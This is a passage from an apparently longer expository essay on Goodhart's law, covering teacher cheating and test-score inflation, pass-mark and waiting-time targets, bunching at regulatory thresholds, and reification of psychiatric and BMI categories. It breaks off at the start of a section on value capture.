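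| Classes | Reading gain on the official test | Reading gain on the supervised test |
|---|---|---|
| All classes in the city | 14.3 | – |
| Large gains and odd answers | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Odd answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains without odd answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The suspicious classes lost more than half their gains, while the classes that Jacob and Levitt had identified as well taught kept theirs.

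Cheating also responded to incentives. From 1996 Chicago put schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and held back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. In classes one standard deviation below the average, each policy raised the rate of cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, compared with an overall rate of 1.1 per cent. Cheating did not clearly change in above-average classes, which were unlikely to face these penalties.

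The Nonpartisan Education Review argues that lax security of this kind is the real source of large score inflation, and that experiments on coaching find only modest effects. Security matters, but lax security is unlikely to explain the inflation in the district that Koretz and colleagues studied. Falsified answers or leaked questions would not have helped pupils with the second version of the test, on which they did nearly as well. If cheating there was about as common as the Chicago estimate, it would also have been too rare to shift the median school's score by six months. Some of the coaching research concerns preparation for college admission tests, which may have little in common with years of lessons built around one examination.

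### Telling improvement from gaming

Supporters of school accountability reply that teachers are supposed to respond to tests. If results show that a class can't do fractions and its teacher spends another month on them, the score rises because the pupils have learned fractions. Koretz accepts that when teachers respond by working harder, teaching for longer or finding better methods, the gains are normally real.

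Moving time from one topic to another is harder to judge. It helps if the new topic matters more, but it inflates scores if teachers drop something important because it is never tested. Over four years, New York's eighth-grade test included six questions on an algebra standard about angles and parallel lines, and none on another about representing numerical information in different ways. A teacher who noticed this could skip the untested standard. Pupils' marks on angles would be accurate, but their total would exaggerate how much algebra they knew.

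Coaching can teach pupils to exploit details of a test that have nothing to do with the subject. A New York standard required seventh-graders to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵ and 7 × 10⁴. In four of the five questions on it, pupils had to pick the largest of four numbers. Koretz points out that a teacher could tell them to pick the number with the largest raised figure and, in a tie, the one with the largest figure in front. Pupils could then answer those four questions correctly without knowing what an exponent is.

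This is gaming, because it raises the score without adding to the goal, but it breaks no rule. Fraud creates a false record. The two can be hard to tell apart. In many Chicago classes, nearly every pupil's paper ended in a long run of the same letter. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a teacher could properly advise pupils to fill in the blanks. A teacher who collected the papers and filled them in committed fraud, though the sheets would look identical. Jacob and Levitt left these cases out of their count. Gaming can also distort a measure more than fraud does, since lawful coaching in every class may affect a district's average more than falsified answers in one class out of twenty.

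Computer scientists study the same distinction under the name strategic classification. In their models, a designer announces a rule for sorting people, such as who will get a loan or a university place, and people change whatever the rule takes into account if the benefit outweighs the effort and expense. In the simplest models, all such changes count as gaming because people's true quality is fixed, and a designer who expects everyone to inflate their scores raises the pass mark to compensate. In other models, some changes can affect quality itself. Changing a feature then counts as improvement if the feature causes the outcome the designer cares about, and as gaming if it is only correlated with that outcome.

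Suppose a university finds that the number of practice problems applicants have solved and the number of mathematics books they have at home both predict success in engineering. The books improve the prediction because they reflect help from parents, which the university can't observe. If the university gives credit for both in admissions, and buying books is easier than solving problems, applicants will buy books. Leaving books out makes the admissions rule less accurate for last year's applicants, who had no reason to buy books to raise their scores. But next year's applicants can then raise their scores only by solving problems, which makes them better engineers.

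To use this distinction, the designer has to know how changing one feature alone would affect the outcome. Schools seldom know this about a teaching method, but they can check whether gains carry over to another test of the same subject. In Kentucky, mathematics scores rose about four times as much on the state's test as on NAEP over three years of rewards and penalties. If NAEP covered what the state wanted pupils to learn, no more than about a quarter of the reported gain was real improvement, and some of that improvement may have had other causes.

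## Cut-offs and classes as targets

A ministry can reward a school for its pupils' average mark or for the share who pass. Schools can respond to either target with coaching or fraud, but a pass rate brings further problems because a pass is a category. If the pass mark is 50, a pupil with 50 marks counts the same as one with 95. The school is rewarded only when a pupil crosses the pass mark, so raising a pupil from 49 to 50 earns it as much as raising one from 5 to 50, and raising a pupil from 50 to 90 earns it nothing. A school can also turn a fail into a pass without any improvement in the pupil's work, for instance by re-marking the paper more leniently.

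### Three pupils and a pass mark of 50

Suppose three pupils would score 30, 48 and 80 on an average day, and luck typically moves a score five marks either way. Their teacher has four hours for extra help. Each hour adds two marks for the pupil at 30, who has the most basic material still to learn, or one mark for either of the others.

| Usual mark | Usual mark after four hours of help | Chance of passing before | Chance of passing after |
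|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | almost none | under 1% |
| 48 | 52 | 34% | 66% |
| 80 | 84 | almost certain | almost certain |

If the ministry pays for the average mark, the school does best by giving all four hours to the pupil at 30, who gains eight marks where either of the others would gain four. If it pays for passes, the school does best by giving all four to the pupil at 48, because the pupil at 30 would still fail after four hours of help. This result depends on help being scarce. With twelve hours, the teacher could bring the pupil at 30 to 54, and the pass-rate target would then favour that pupil.

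The pupil at 80 could slip to 65 and still be almost certain to pass, so the school can also take time away from its strongest pupils. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call these threshold effects. A target gives people below it a reason to improve and people above it a reason to let their performance fall back towards it. If a ministry tries to prevent this by basing each school's target on its own results from last year, a school that does very well gets a harder target. For the same reason, a prudent Soviet factory director would beat the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. Bevan and Hood point out that reducing either problem tends to make the other worse.

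The three-pupil argument can be checked against what happened in Chicago's schools after the city's 1996 reforms and after the federal No Child Left Behind Act introduced a similar system in 2002. *Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared pupils tested after each reform with earlier pupils who started with similar scores. Both times, pupils in the middle of the range made noteworthy gains in reading and mathematics, but the least advantaged pupils did not.

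The standard for proficiency was stricter in some grades and years than in others, and the results suggest that teachers moved their effort towards pupils near whichever pass mark was in force. A reform might also suit average pupils for unrelated reasons, such as a textbook pitched at their level, but a textbook would not explain that shift. The scores are still a proxy for learning, and some of the gain in the middle may have come from coaching for the test. The study shows only that the weakest pupils missed an improvement that others received, not that they learned less than before.

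### Ambulances that arrived in under eight minutes

From 1996, English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03 the government made the target a key part of the star ratings it published for each service, which put ambulance managers under the same pressure as hospital managers. By the end of that year, even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

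Inspectors then looked at the distribution of recorded times. In an ordinary service, the number of responses falls unevenly as response time increases, with no spike at eight minutes. Other services had a tall spike at eight minutes and few responses just after it. Bevan and Hood take this as a strong sign that staff had reclassified times between eight and nine minutes as under eight. The inspectors found "corrected" times in a third of services.

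The spike alone does not prove falsification, because crews hurrying to beat the limit would also produce some crowding below it. Altered times of this kind also cannot easily explain the whole improvement. Raising a service from 40 to 70 per cent this way would have required altering the times of three calls in ten, all falling within a single minute.

But the rules did not make clear when the clock started, and they left staff room to judge which calls were life-threatening. The share of emergency calls that services put in that class ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Critics also alleged that some services had moved their depots from the country to the towns, which would have brought help sooner to many patients but made others wait longer. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and Bevan and Hood conclude that the size of the genuine improvement is unknown.

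Some hospitals also met a target by relabelling. They had to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission, so they put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Others kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, the limit for time spent inside. In 2004–05, official figures showed 96 per cent of patients spending less than four hours in the department, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed reported this. Patients may misremember, but a gap of 19 percentage points is large.

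A target that covers one class of patients can also harm those outside it. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, according to the hospital's incident reports, and the true number was probably higher. Ambulance services had no target for patients who were not in immediate need, and some of them waited several hours, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*.

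### How to measure bunching

Economists use the term "bunching" for a pile-up beside a threshold. They measure it by comparing the observed distribution with the smooth one they would expect without the threshold. Suppose the pass mark in an exam is 50, and the rest of the distribution suggests that about 20 pupils should score each of 48, 49, 50 and 51. The examiners report 12, 6, 40 and 22. There are 22 more pupils than expected at 50 and 51, and 22 fewer at 48 and 49, so the pass mark seems to have moved about 22 pupils from just below it to 50 or 51. The counts don't show whether those pupils studied harder or had generous examiners.

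*Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. At a kink, the rate changes, as when a tax takes 40 pence of each further pound instead of 20. At a notch, the total amount owed or received jumps, as when a family whose income rises by a pound loses an entire benefit. A pass mark that decides whether a school gets a bonus is a notch.

Japan's fuel-economy rules contained a whole staircase of notches. They set a lower target for heavier cars, and the target fell in steps. A car weighing 1,510 kg had a target of 13 kilometres per litre, but at 1,520 kg the target dropped to 10.5. Each company had to meet its targets on average across the cars it sold, so adding ten kilograms to a car just below a step made the company's task much easier. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, measured the response like this:

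1. They sorted the versions of cars on sale from 2001 to 2008 into groups 10 kg wide.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the number in each group, leaving out the groups exactly at the steps.
3. They read from the curve how many versions to expect at each step, and subtracted this from the actual number.
4. Because the extra cars must have come from somewhere, they raised the curve at the weights just below each step until the expected and actual totals agreed, and repeated the calculation until the answer settled.

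At 1,520 kg there were about 389 versions, 3.75 times the 104 or so expected from the curve. At 2,020 kg there were 8.5 times as many as expected. Ito and Sallee estimate that manufacturers made about 10 per cent of vehicles heavier because of the rules, by an average of 110 kg. This is probably an underestimate, because the method assumes that no car moved up more than one step.

When the government introduced a new staircase in 2009, with its steps at different weights, the bunches moved to the new steps. Engineering reasons for favouring certain weights would not explain that move. The fitted curve alone could not rule out those reasons, because it is only a guess at how weights would have been distributed without the steps.

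The extra weight was real, unlike a doctored ambulance time, but it worked against the purpose of the rules because heavier cars burn more fuel. They are also more dangerous to other people on the road, a danger whose cost Ito and Sallee put very roughly at $1 billion a year. Ed Crooks of the *Financial Times* connected their study with Goodhart's law. The connection holds if we treat weight as the proxy, since officials used it to stand for how hard it is to make a particular car economical. They had drawn the standards to fit the relation between weight and fuel economy in existing cars, which would have been the best choice only if nobody could change a car's weight in response.

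Bunching is better evidence that people respond to a threshold than of what they would do under another rule. Einav, Finkelstein and Schrimpf, in *Bunching at the Kink*, studied older Americans whose spending on medicines bunched at the point where their insurance became less generous. Several economic models reproduced this bunching equally well but made very different predictions about spending under other insurance contracts. The usual method of measuring bunching can also overestimate it, as Marx (2018) found for charities in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*. Marx recommends following the same organisations over time.

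### A poverty score of 47

In Colombia, researchers had surveys in which nobody had a reason to cheat, so they did not have to rely on a fitted curve. From 1994, municipal officials interviewed families in poorer neighbourhoods about their housing, schooling, income and access to utilities. A formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance, and later other benefits.

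Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. At first the scores formed a smooth curve. Some time after July 1997 the government explained the formula to municipal officials, and from 1998 far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it. The gap grew in the following years.

Camacho and Conover calculated the same score from national household surveys made in 1993, 1997 and 2003, and found no drop at 47 in any of them. This is also evidence against the obvious innocent explanation, a recession in 1999. A recession would lower many scores, but its effect would not stop at 47, and any lasting effect should have appeared in the 2003 survey. The formula does not explain the drop either, since the billions of possible combinations of answers produce no break at that point.

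The recorded answers usually added up to the recorded score, so whoever cheated had mostly changed the answers rather than the calculation. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but all had a score of 31 and identical answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97 per cent fell below the cut-off, compared with about half of those in the 1993 survey.

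Some families may have lied to the interviewers, but 45,000 identical records are hard to explain unless officials were involved. Politics provides a motive. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was larger in places where the previous election had been close. Closeness made no such difference in the other periods Camacho and Conover checked. Earlier, when many people still believed that an interview was enough to qualify them, one tactic had been to hold more interviews before elections. Once voters understood that they needed a low score, and officials knew how to produce one, the interviews stopped peaking at elections and the drop appeared.

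By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. If everyone who should have qualified did so, about one in four people in the eligible class did not belong there. The cost was about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that the cheating would have done some good if the formula had missed people in need, but connections are a poor way to find them.

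### What a sliding scale costs instead

Cut-offs have advantages, despite the example of Colombia. Many decisions are yes or no, such as whether a university admits an applicant. A cut-off is also easy to run, because officials need accurate scores only near the line. If scores of 20 and 25 both qualify, nobody has to establish which one a family has. And a published line is hard to apply arbitrarily, because a clerk without discretion has to falsify a record to favour a cousin, and an auditor may discover the change. The economist Joel Slemrod, writing in the eJournal of Tax Research's *10th Anniversary Edition* (2013), finds notches generally inferior to smoother taxes, but allows that they may be justified if they save administrative costs or if people notice and understand them more easily.

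A hypothetical subsidy shows how replacing a cut-off with a sliding scale changes the gain from lowering a family's score. Under the cut-off, every family with a score of 47 or less receives $100. Under the scale, a family at 27 or below receives $100, and the amount falls by $2.50 a point until it reaches zero at 67. Taking five points off a score of 52 gains the family $100 under the cut-off, while taking five points off a score of 40 gains it nothing. Under the scale, either reduction gains the family $12.50.

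Which rule leads to more cheating depends on what cheating costs. If each false record carries a risk or a bribe worth $30, any lie of less than 12 points is unprofitable under the scale, while the family at 52 still gains $70 under the cut-off. If small exaggerations cost almost nothing, only families slightly above the line have a reason to cheat under the cut-off, while everyone across 40 points has one under the scale. The scale also reduces an honest family's subsidy each time its circumstances improve, whereas under the cut-off most families could become a little better off without losing any subsidy.

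Distortions are also harder to identify under a smooth rule, as Ito and Sallee note, because they are small and spread along the whole scale instead of piling up beside a threshold. Since 2012, American fuel-economy targets have fallen smoothly as a car's footprint, the area between its wheels, increases. Every extra bit of footprint lowers the target, so manufacturers have a reason to enlarge every car slightly, whereas under Japan's stepped targets a car in the middle of a step gained nothing from another 20 kilograms.

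A single standard for all cars would remove the reason to add weight, but it would require far more of large cars than of small ones. In Ito and Sallee's simulations, the weight-based rule met the fuel-economy goal more efficiently than a single standard, even though the added weight cancelled part of the benefit. A single standard did better only when companies that found it expensive to save fuel could pay others to save more.

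A scale also has to reward the right differences. Paying schools for the average mark helps the pupil at 30 only because that pupil gains most from an hour of teaching. If the pupil at 80 gained most, a school trying to raise its average would give all the help to its strongest pupil. A ministry that wants every child to be able to read a contract or a medicine label may then reasonably prefer a cut-off, because its goal is something like a threshold.

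A patient is hardly worse off if the ambulance arrives at 8:01 rather than 7:59, so emergencies have no such threshold at eight minutes. Public Finance reports that a national review of the English ambulance targets replaced eight minutes with seven and counted the arrival of the right vehicle. The seven minutes is an average, so a service gets credit for every minute it saves, but it can also offset a very long wait in a village with several quick arrivals in town. The National Health Service therefore added a cut-off as a second standard, under which nine in ten of these calls should get a response within 15 minutes.

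## When a descriptive category becomes a standard

A 2.1 records how well a student did in British university examinations, but many students, parents and employers also think it is the result a competent student ought to get. Strathern, following Hoskin, saw "is" and "ought" merge in such marks. Once teachers marked written examinations in numbers, a mark could record how one student had done and also set a level for the next to reach. Hoskin believed that modern accountability grew out of this. *'Improving ratings'* therefore presents higher education as involved in the origins of audit as well as being a recent target of it.

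Two steps lead from such a description to a standard. One is reification, which means treating a category made for convenience as if it were a thing in the world. An employer who speaks of "2.1 people" has reified a degree class that usually starts at 60 marks, and may expect someone with 61 to differ in kind from someone with 59. The other is the step from "is" to "ought", in which people treat belonging to a class, or being typical, as how things should be. Either step can occur without the other. Believers in astrology reify star signs without thinking that everyone should have a particular sign. Drivers accept a speed limit of 70 miles an hour as a standard without thinking that it marks a natural division between speeds.

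An invented example shows what the step to "ought" requires.

1. A seven-year-old reads less well than nine in ten children of the same age.
2. Children who read this badly at seven usually struggle at secondary school.
3. Struggling at school is bad for a child, and extra lessons would prevent enough of it to be worth their cost.
4. The school therefore ought to give this child extra lessons.

Researchers can establish the first two claims by testing children and following them up. They can also establish part of the third, which is how much the lessons help. But they can't determine from test results that struggling is bad, or how much money is worth spending to prevent it. Those judgments need a separate argument about value. Being in the lowest tenth is not in itself a reason for concern, because a tenth of children will be there however well they all read.

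Reification, or treating a category as a real thing, makes it easy to overlook the missing argument for using that category as a standard. Parents who hear that their child has a reading disorder seldom ask why the school should help, because the word "disorder" already implies that something is wrong.

### Diagnoses written so that psychiatrists would agree

The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) lists disorders and the criteria for diagnosing them. Its first two editions gave little guidance on diagnosis. Hyman (2010), in *The Diagnosis of Mental Disorders*, recalls that in the 1970s schizophrenia seemed to be twice as common in the United States as in Britain. The difference mattered because lithium, then a new treatment, worked for bipolar disorder but not for schizophrenia.

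The third edition, published in 1980, introduced explicit rules so that two psychiatrists who saw the same patient would reach the same diagnosis. A diagnosis of schizophrenia now required six months of continuous illness at some point. American psychiatrists had also been diagnosing it in patients with shorter illnesses, and once they stopped, the difference between the countries disappeared. Some of their patients now had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder and could try lithium.

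There was no evidence that six months was the right limit. The World Health Organization's manual, the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), requires only one month. For major depression, DSM requires five of nine symptoms for at least two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on the third edition, explained the choice of five by saying that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much", as quoted by the psychiatrist Awais Aftab in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026). The rule allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom.

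### Hyman's charge of reification

Hyman directed the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), the main American funder of research on mental illness, from 1996 to 2001. He came to think that these working definitions had become an "epistemic prison". Most researchers knew the categories were provisional, but grant review panels almost always required DSM diagnoses, and journal editors generally did too.

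The categories also delayed drug development. Poor working memory and weak control over thought disable many people with schizophrenia, even when drugs relieve their hallucinations and delusions. DSM's criteria did not mention these problems, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said it could not on its own accept them as a target for new drugs. Regulators, companies and academics had to hold a series of special meetings before drug makers had a route to approval.

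Hyman gives several reasons to doubt that the DSM's boundaries are natural. If they were, borderline cases should be rare, but the symptoms of depression, autism and attention deficit disorder vary smoothly across the population. Small differences in the wording of criteria also change who qualifies for a diagnosis. Andrews and colleagues compared the DSM and ICD criteria in 1999 and found 83 per cent agreement for a depressive episode but only 35 per cent for post-traumatic stress disorder. Many patients qualify for several diagnoses at once, while others fit none exactly and receive the label "not otherwise specified". In one Scottish family, relatives with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and recurrent depression had the same chromosomal rearrangement.

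Reifying a category can also keep people from collecting evidence against it. In the 1990s, many research groups looking for genes recorded only enough about each patient to establish a DSM diagnosis, so if the diagnostic boundaries were wrong, nobody could redraw them from the data. Most drug trials enrolled patients with a single "pure" disorder, who may be an unusual minority of those with some conditions. In a large trial with more typical patients, depression treatments worked less well for the many who also had other symptoms, such as anxiety.

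Hyman does not conclude that the major disorders are inventions. Psychiatrists find similar conditions in many cultures and in centuries-old writings, and most run in families. About 1 per cent of people have schizophrenia, but the risk for someone with a sibling who has it is about 9 per cent. Critical Psychiatry's *Conceptual understanding of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026) quotes a 2021 paper in which Hyman makes a stronger claim, that psychiatric disorders are "certainly not" natural kinds. Whether his evidence supports this depends on what a natural kind is. Fried (2026) compares disorders with biological species understood as clusters of properties, along the lines of Boyd's theory. Hyman's findings are strong evidence against disorders having sharp boundaries or single causes, but much weaker evidence against their being loose clusters.

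### The Research Domain Criteria

In 2013 Thomas Insel, Hyman's successor, announced that NIMH would move its research away from DSM categories. In the statement, reprinted in The Health Care Blog's *Transforming Diagnosis* (2013), Insel asked readers to imagine doctors giving up the electrocardiogram because many patients with chest pain have a normal one. The test detects only some causes of chest pain. Similarly, a biological test might identify some patients in each of two DSM categories, and researchers would have rejected it because it matched neither category.

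NIMH's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria, is a framework for research, not diagnosis. As NIMH's *Revolutionizing the Study of Mental Disorders* explains, researchers study brain functions along a range from normal to abnormal. A team studying fear with DSM categories might compare 50 people who have panic disorder with 50 healthy people. Using the newer framework, it could recruit everyone who comes to an anxiety clinic, measure how strongly each person reacts to a threat, and see whether the reaction predicts who benefits from treatment.

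The announcement alarmed psychiatrists, whose new edition of DSM was due the following month. Insel and the association's president-elect, Jeffrey Lieberman, soon issued a joint statement, reproduced in Dx Revision Watch's *NIMH Director issues joint statement with APA President-elect on DSM's validity* (2013). They said the new approach would take years to fulfil its promise. By 2026 regulators had still not approved any treatment that a company had explicitly developed on these principles, and clinicians continued to diagnose by the older criteria. The framework could also come to confine research, as DSM had. If applicants have to fit their projects into NIMH's list of functions to get money, they may start to treat that list as they once treated DSM's.

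### The defence of the manual and the plans for its next edition

A defender of the DSM can accept most of this criticism. In January 2026 an American Psychiatric Association committee chaired by Maria Oquendo published its strategy for the next edition. A forum post, *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Andy, 2026), reproduces long passages from it. The committee accepts as valid the concern that the manual does not "carve nature at its joints". It replies that nobody has yet found the joints, and that clinicians need some way to provide care in the meantime. It also argues that clinicians have to choose among a few options, so categories are useful even where symptoms vary smoothly.

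In Parker's terms, this defends the categories as adequate for one purpose. Agreed definitions helped psychiatrists decide whom to treat with lithium, and this did not depend on schizophrenia being a single disease. That success gives little reason to use the same definitions in a search for genes.

Ghaemi and Ruffalo, in Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026), find the defence inadequate. They call a diagnosis valid if it corresponds to a real illness, which is narrower than the usual meaning of validity in testing. They argue that researchers in the 1970s had identified 14 valid diagnoses, that the third edition expanded these to 292, and that the other 278 were therefore invalid. They write that such a classification is worse than useless, like a false dictionary. But they count every unvalidated diagnosis as false, and an untested category may turn out to be a good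 one. Aftab makes the more plausible claim that support varies greatly between diagnoses, and wants the manual to indicate how strong it is for each.

The committee's plans would loosen the categories without abolishing them. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026), an assessment would have four parts: the patient's circumstances, biological factors, diagnoses, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur in many disorders. A clinician with little information could record only a broad category, such as psychosis, and leave the specific diagnosis until later. The manual would be online and updated frequently, although WBHM (2026) reports that the association has set no strict timeline.

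The committee hopes to discourage reification by recording symptoms that cut across diagnoses and by educating clinicians and the public. Hyman had argued that the fourth edition's cautionary statements, if people read them at all, did little to protect many groups of users from it. The committee also wants to change "Statistical" in the title to "Scientific", and Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) reported in May that the association will rename the manual. The new title may well undermine this education, because readers are likely to trust a category more if it comes from a "scientific" manual.

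### Which differences call for treatment

Even complete knowledge of causes would not settle which conditions are disorders. The DSM listed homosexuality as a disorder until December 1973, when the American Psychiatric Association's board voted to remove it. The case for removal relied partly on evidence and partly on the value judgement that being in a minority is not a defect. In 1957, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker had shown that experts could not tell gay men from straight men by their personality test results, which undermined the belief that gay men were generally ill-adjusted. Finding a gene for homosexuality would have helped explain its cause without settling whether anyone should treat it.

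Jerome Wakefield, an American scholar of social work and psychiatry, tries to separate fact from value by defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction, meaning that some mechanism in the person fails to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure causes harm by the standards of that person's society. *Definitions of "Mental Disorder" from DSM-III to DSM-5* describes his dispute with critics who hold that "function" is a value concept. Wakefield replies that evolution determines what a mechanism is for, whatever anyone thinks of it. Even if he is right, calling a dysfunction harmful still requires an argument about value.

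Value judgements also affect the details of the criteria. *The DSM validation method and its decision points* argues that people validating a category face some decisions they cannot make without a value judgement. Prolonged grief disorder, for example, can be diagnosed only once a year has passed since the death. Aftab writes that the manual's makers reportedly chose a longer period than research supported because they feared a public backlash against treating mourning as an illness. Concern about stigmatising the bereaved is a respectable reason for a cautious limit, but it is not evidence of when grief changes in kind.

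Once insurers pay by diagnosis, listing a disorder in the manual also gives patients a claim to treatment. The association removed Rett syndrome, a severe disorder of development, after scientists discovered its genetic basis. Some American insurers then stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms, although the patients were as ill as before. Hyman describes the opposite case, in which clinicians stretch a diagnosis so that a patient with milder symptoms can get reimbursement.

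The DSM's influence may be weakening. Aftab (2026), in *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis*, writes that the FDA does not require DSM categories for drug development and that clinicians can bill with ICD codes alone. Oquendo's committee, however, writes that American insurers use the ICD's codes but the DSM's descriptions and criteria. If so, clinicians who stop using the DSM could still have to meet its criteria when they bill insurers.

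### Body mass index

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. It began as a statistic about populations. In the 1830s the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet noticed that among adults, weight rises roughly with the square of height. Although he was not studying obesity, he did treat a description as a standard, since he regarded the average man as a model of beauty and goodness.

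The physiologist Ancel Keys and his colleagues named the body mass index (BMI) in 1972. They compared several formulas with measurements of body fat in more than 7,000 men, and found BMI at least as good as the others. Health authorities later set limits of 25 for overweight and 30 for obesity. When the US National Institutes of Health adopted 25 in 1998, replacing limits between 27 and 28, more than 25 million Americans were newly classified as overweight. In 2013 the American Medical Association declared obesity a disease. Its scientific council had advised against this, partly because BMI was such an imperfect way of identifying obesity.

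In January 2025 a commission of the journal *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology* proposed that doctors should use BMI to study populations or screen patients, but not by itself to diagnose obesity. For a diagnosis, they should confirm that the patient has excess fat, by measuring either body fat directly or the waist. A high BMI and one high waist measurement are enough, as are high results on two different waist measures at any BMI. Above a BMI of 40, doctors may assume excess fat.

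| | Weight | BMI | Waist | Hips | Obese by BMI alone | Obese under the commission's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rower | 95 kg | 31.0 | 86 cm | 102 cm | Yes | No |
| Office worker | 95 kg | 31.0 | 108 cm | 108 cm | Yes | Yes |
| Retired teacher | 76 kg | 24.8 | 97 cm | 98 cm | No | Yes |

The retired teacher qualifies because his waist is more than half his height and more than 0.9 times his hips.

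The commission also separated having too much fat from being ill. A patient has clinical obesity, which it regards as a disease, if excess fat has impaired how an organ works or severely limits daily activities. A patient whose organs still work normally has preclinical obesity, which usually means a higher risk of later illness. This distinction rightly bases the argument for treatment on harm and risk instead of a position on a scale, but an insurer may treat "preclinical" as a reason not to pay for prevention. When Lindsay Fourman and colleagues applied the new rule to about 300,000 American adults, the share with obesity rose from roughly 40 to roughly 70 per cent.

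### Hacking's looping effect

People, unlike stones, may change when they learn how others classify them. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effect" for cases in which these changes lead experts to alter the category.

1. Experts define a class of people and describe its typical members.
2. People in the class, and those around them, learn of the description and behave differently.
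3. The description no longer fits the members well.
4. Experts revise it, and people respond to the new version.

Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality, which the DSM renamed dissociative identity disorder in 1994. Psychiatrists had reported only a handful of cases in the fifty years before 1970, but after popular books and films about the condition, American clinicians diagnosed thousands. Early patients had two or three personalities, but Hacking reports that within about a decade the average was 17. Therapists had learned to look for more, patients had learned what therapists expected, and having many personalities became part of the standard description of the condition. Some clinicians reply that earlier psychiatrists had missed the condition. That could explain why there were more patients, but it less easily explains why each had more personalities.

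Better measurements exist for the second step alone. In 1978 Brian Haynes and colleagues reported that Canadian steelworkers' absence from work through illness rose by 80 per cent after a screening programme told them they had high blood pressure, compared with 9 per cent among employees in general. The label changed how the men behaved, but it created no loop, because doctors define high blood pressure by a reading, not by absences. Psychiatric categories are more prone to such a loop, since their criteria include what people feel, do and report about themselves. Veldmeijer and van Os (2026), in *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, argue that thinking in DSM's terms can act as an "identity intervention" on patients. They draw on their own experience, one as a patient and the other as a psychiatrist, so they show how this can happen but not how often.

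Hacking thought that looping set kinds of people apart from natural kinds such as quarks, which are unaffected by what physicists call them. The British philosopher Rachel Cooper argued in 2004 that human kinds may still be natural kinds despite looping. In 2010 Muhammad Ali Khalidi pointed out that classification changes other things too. Breeders sort dogs by type and choose which to mate according to the type they want, which changes what dogs of that type are like. Hacking's answer to such cases was that only people change in response to knowing how others have classified them.

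The objection shows that there is no sharp division between human kinds and all others. A psychiatrist and a dog breeder both need to check from time to time whether an old description still fits. But awareness matters in practice, because a person who understands a classification can dispute it. Gay activists disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's meetings in the early 1970s, argued with its members, and helped bring about the 1973 vote.

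### Categories that are meant to be norms

Health workers in many countries used to treat a growth chart as a norm for all babies, although it described how one group of children had grown, largely formula-fed children in Ohio. Breastfed babies gain weight more slowly after the first few months, so healthy ones could seem to be falling behind, and their mothers might get advice to add formula.

In 2006 the World Health Organization replaced its earlier child growth chart with one that was deliberately normative. Researchers had measured about 8,500 children in six countries, choosing families in which the mother breastfed and did not smoke, and whose surroundings were unlikely to hold back growth. The organization called the new chart a standard because it describes how children should grow, whereas a reference records how some children did grow. People who disagree with the standard can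 dispute specific choices, such as the conditions used to select the families.

Blood pressure shows that people can dispute a threshold without claiming that the body changes in kind at that point. Hyman sees it as a model for psychiatry because doctors openly treat its thresholds as a matter of policy, guided by data on later illness. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of American adults with the condition from about 32 to 46 per cent. They relied heavily on a trial in which more intensive treatment had reduced heart disease and deaths but caused more fainting and kidney injury. The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the change, in part because it thought the guideline gave too much weight to this trial and too little to the harms of treatment.

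## When the score replaces the value

Doctors can argue about where to set the threshold for high blood pressure because they agree on its purpose, which is to prevent heart attacks and strokes. In other cases people lose sight of the purpose and begin to want the number itself. A teacher who games an exam for a bonus has not done this, because they still know that marks are not learning. Two other teachers might give the same lessons but would react differently to new circumstances, because one has come to believe that marks and learning are the same thing, while the other cares about marks whether or not they reflect learning.

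| Teacher | Pupils do badly on an unfamiliar test of the same subject | The bonus ends |
|---|---|---|
| Games the marks | Is not surprised, and carries on | Stops drilling |
| Mistakes marks for learning | Is surprised, and changes the lessons | Carries on drilling |
| Has come to care about marks | Is not much troubled, and carries on | Carries on drilling |

Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for mistaking a measure for the goal it represents. In value capture, a person comes to care about the score instead of the original goal. Either can hide a Goodhart effect, because people need to keep the goal in mind to notice that the proxy has drifted away from it. For example, a school that wants only high marks has no reason to give its pupils a second test to check whether those marks still reflect what they have learned.

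### Nguyen's account of value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, sets three conditions:

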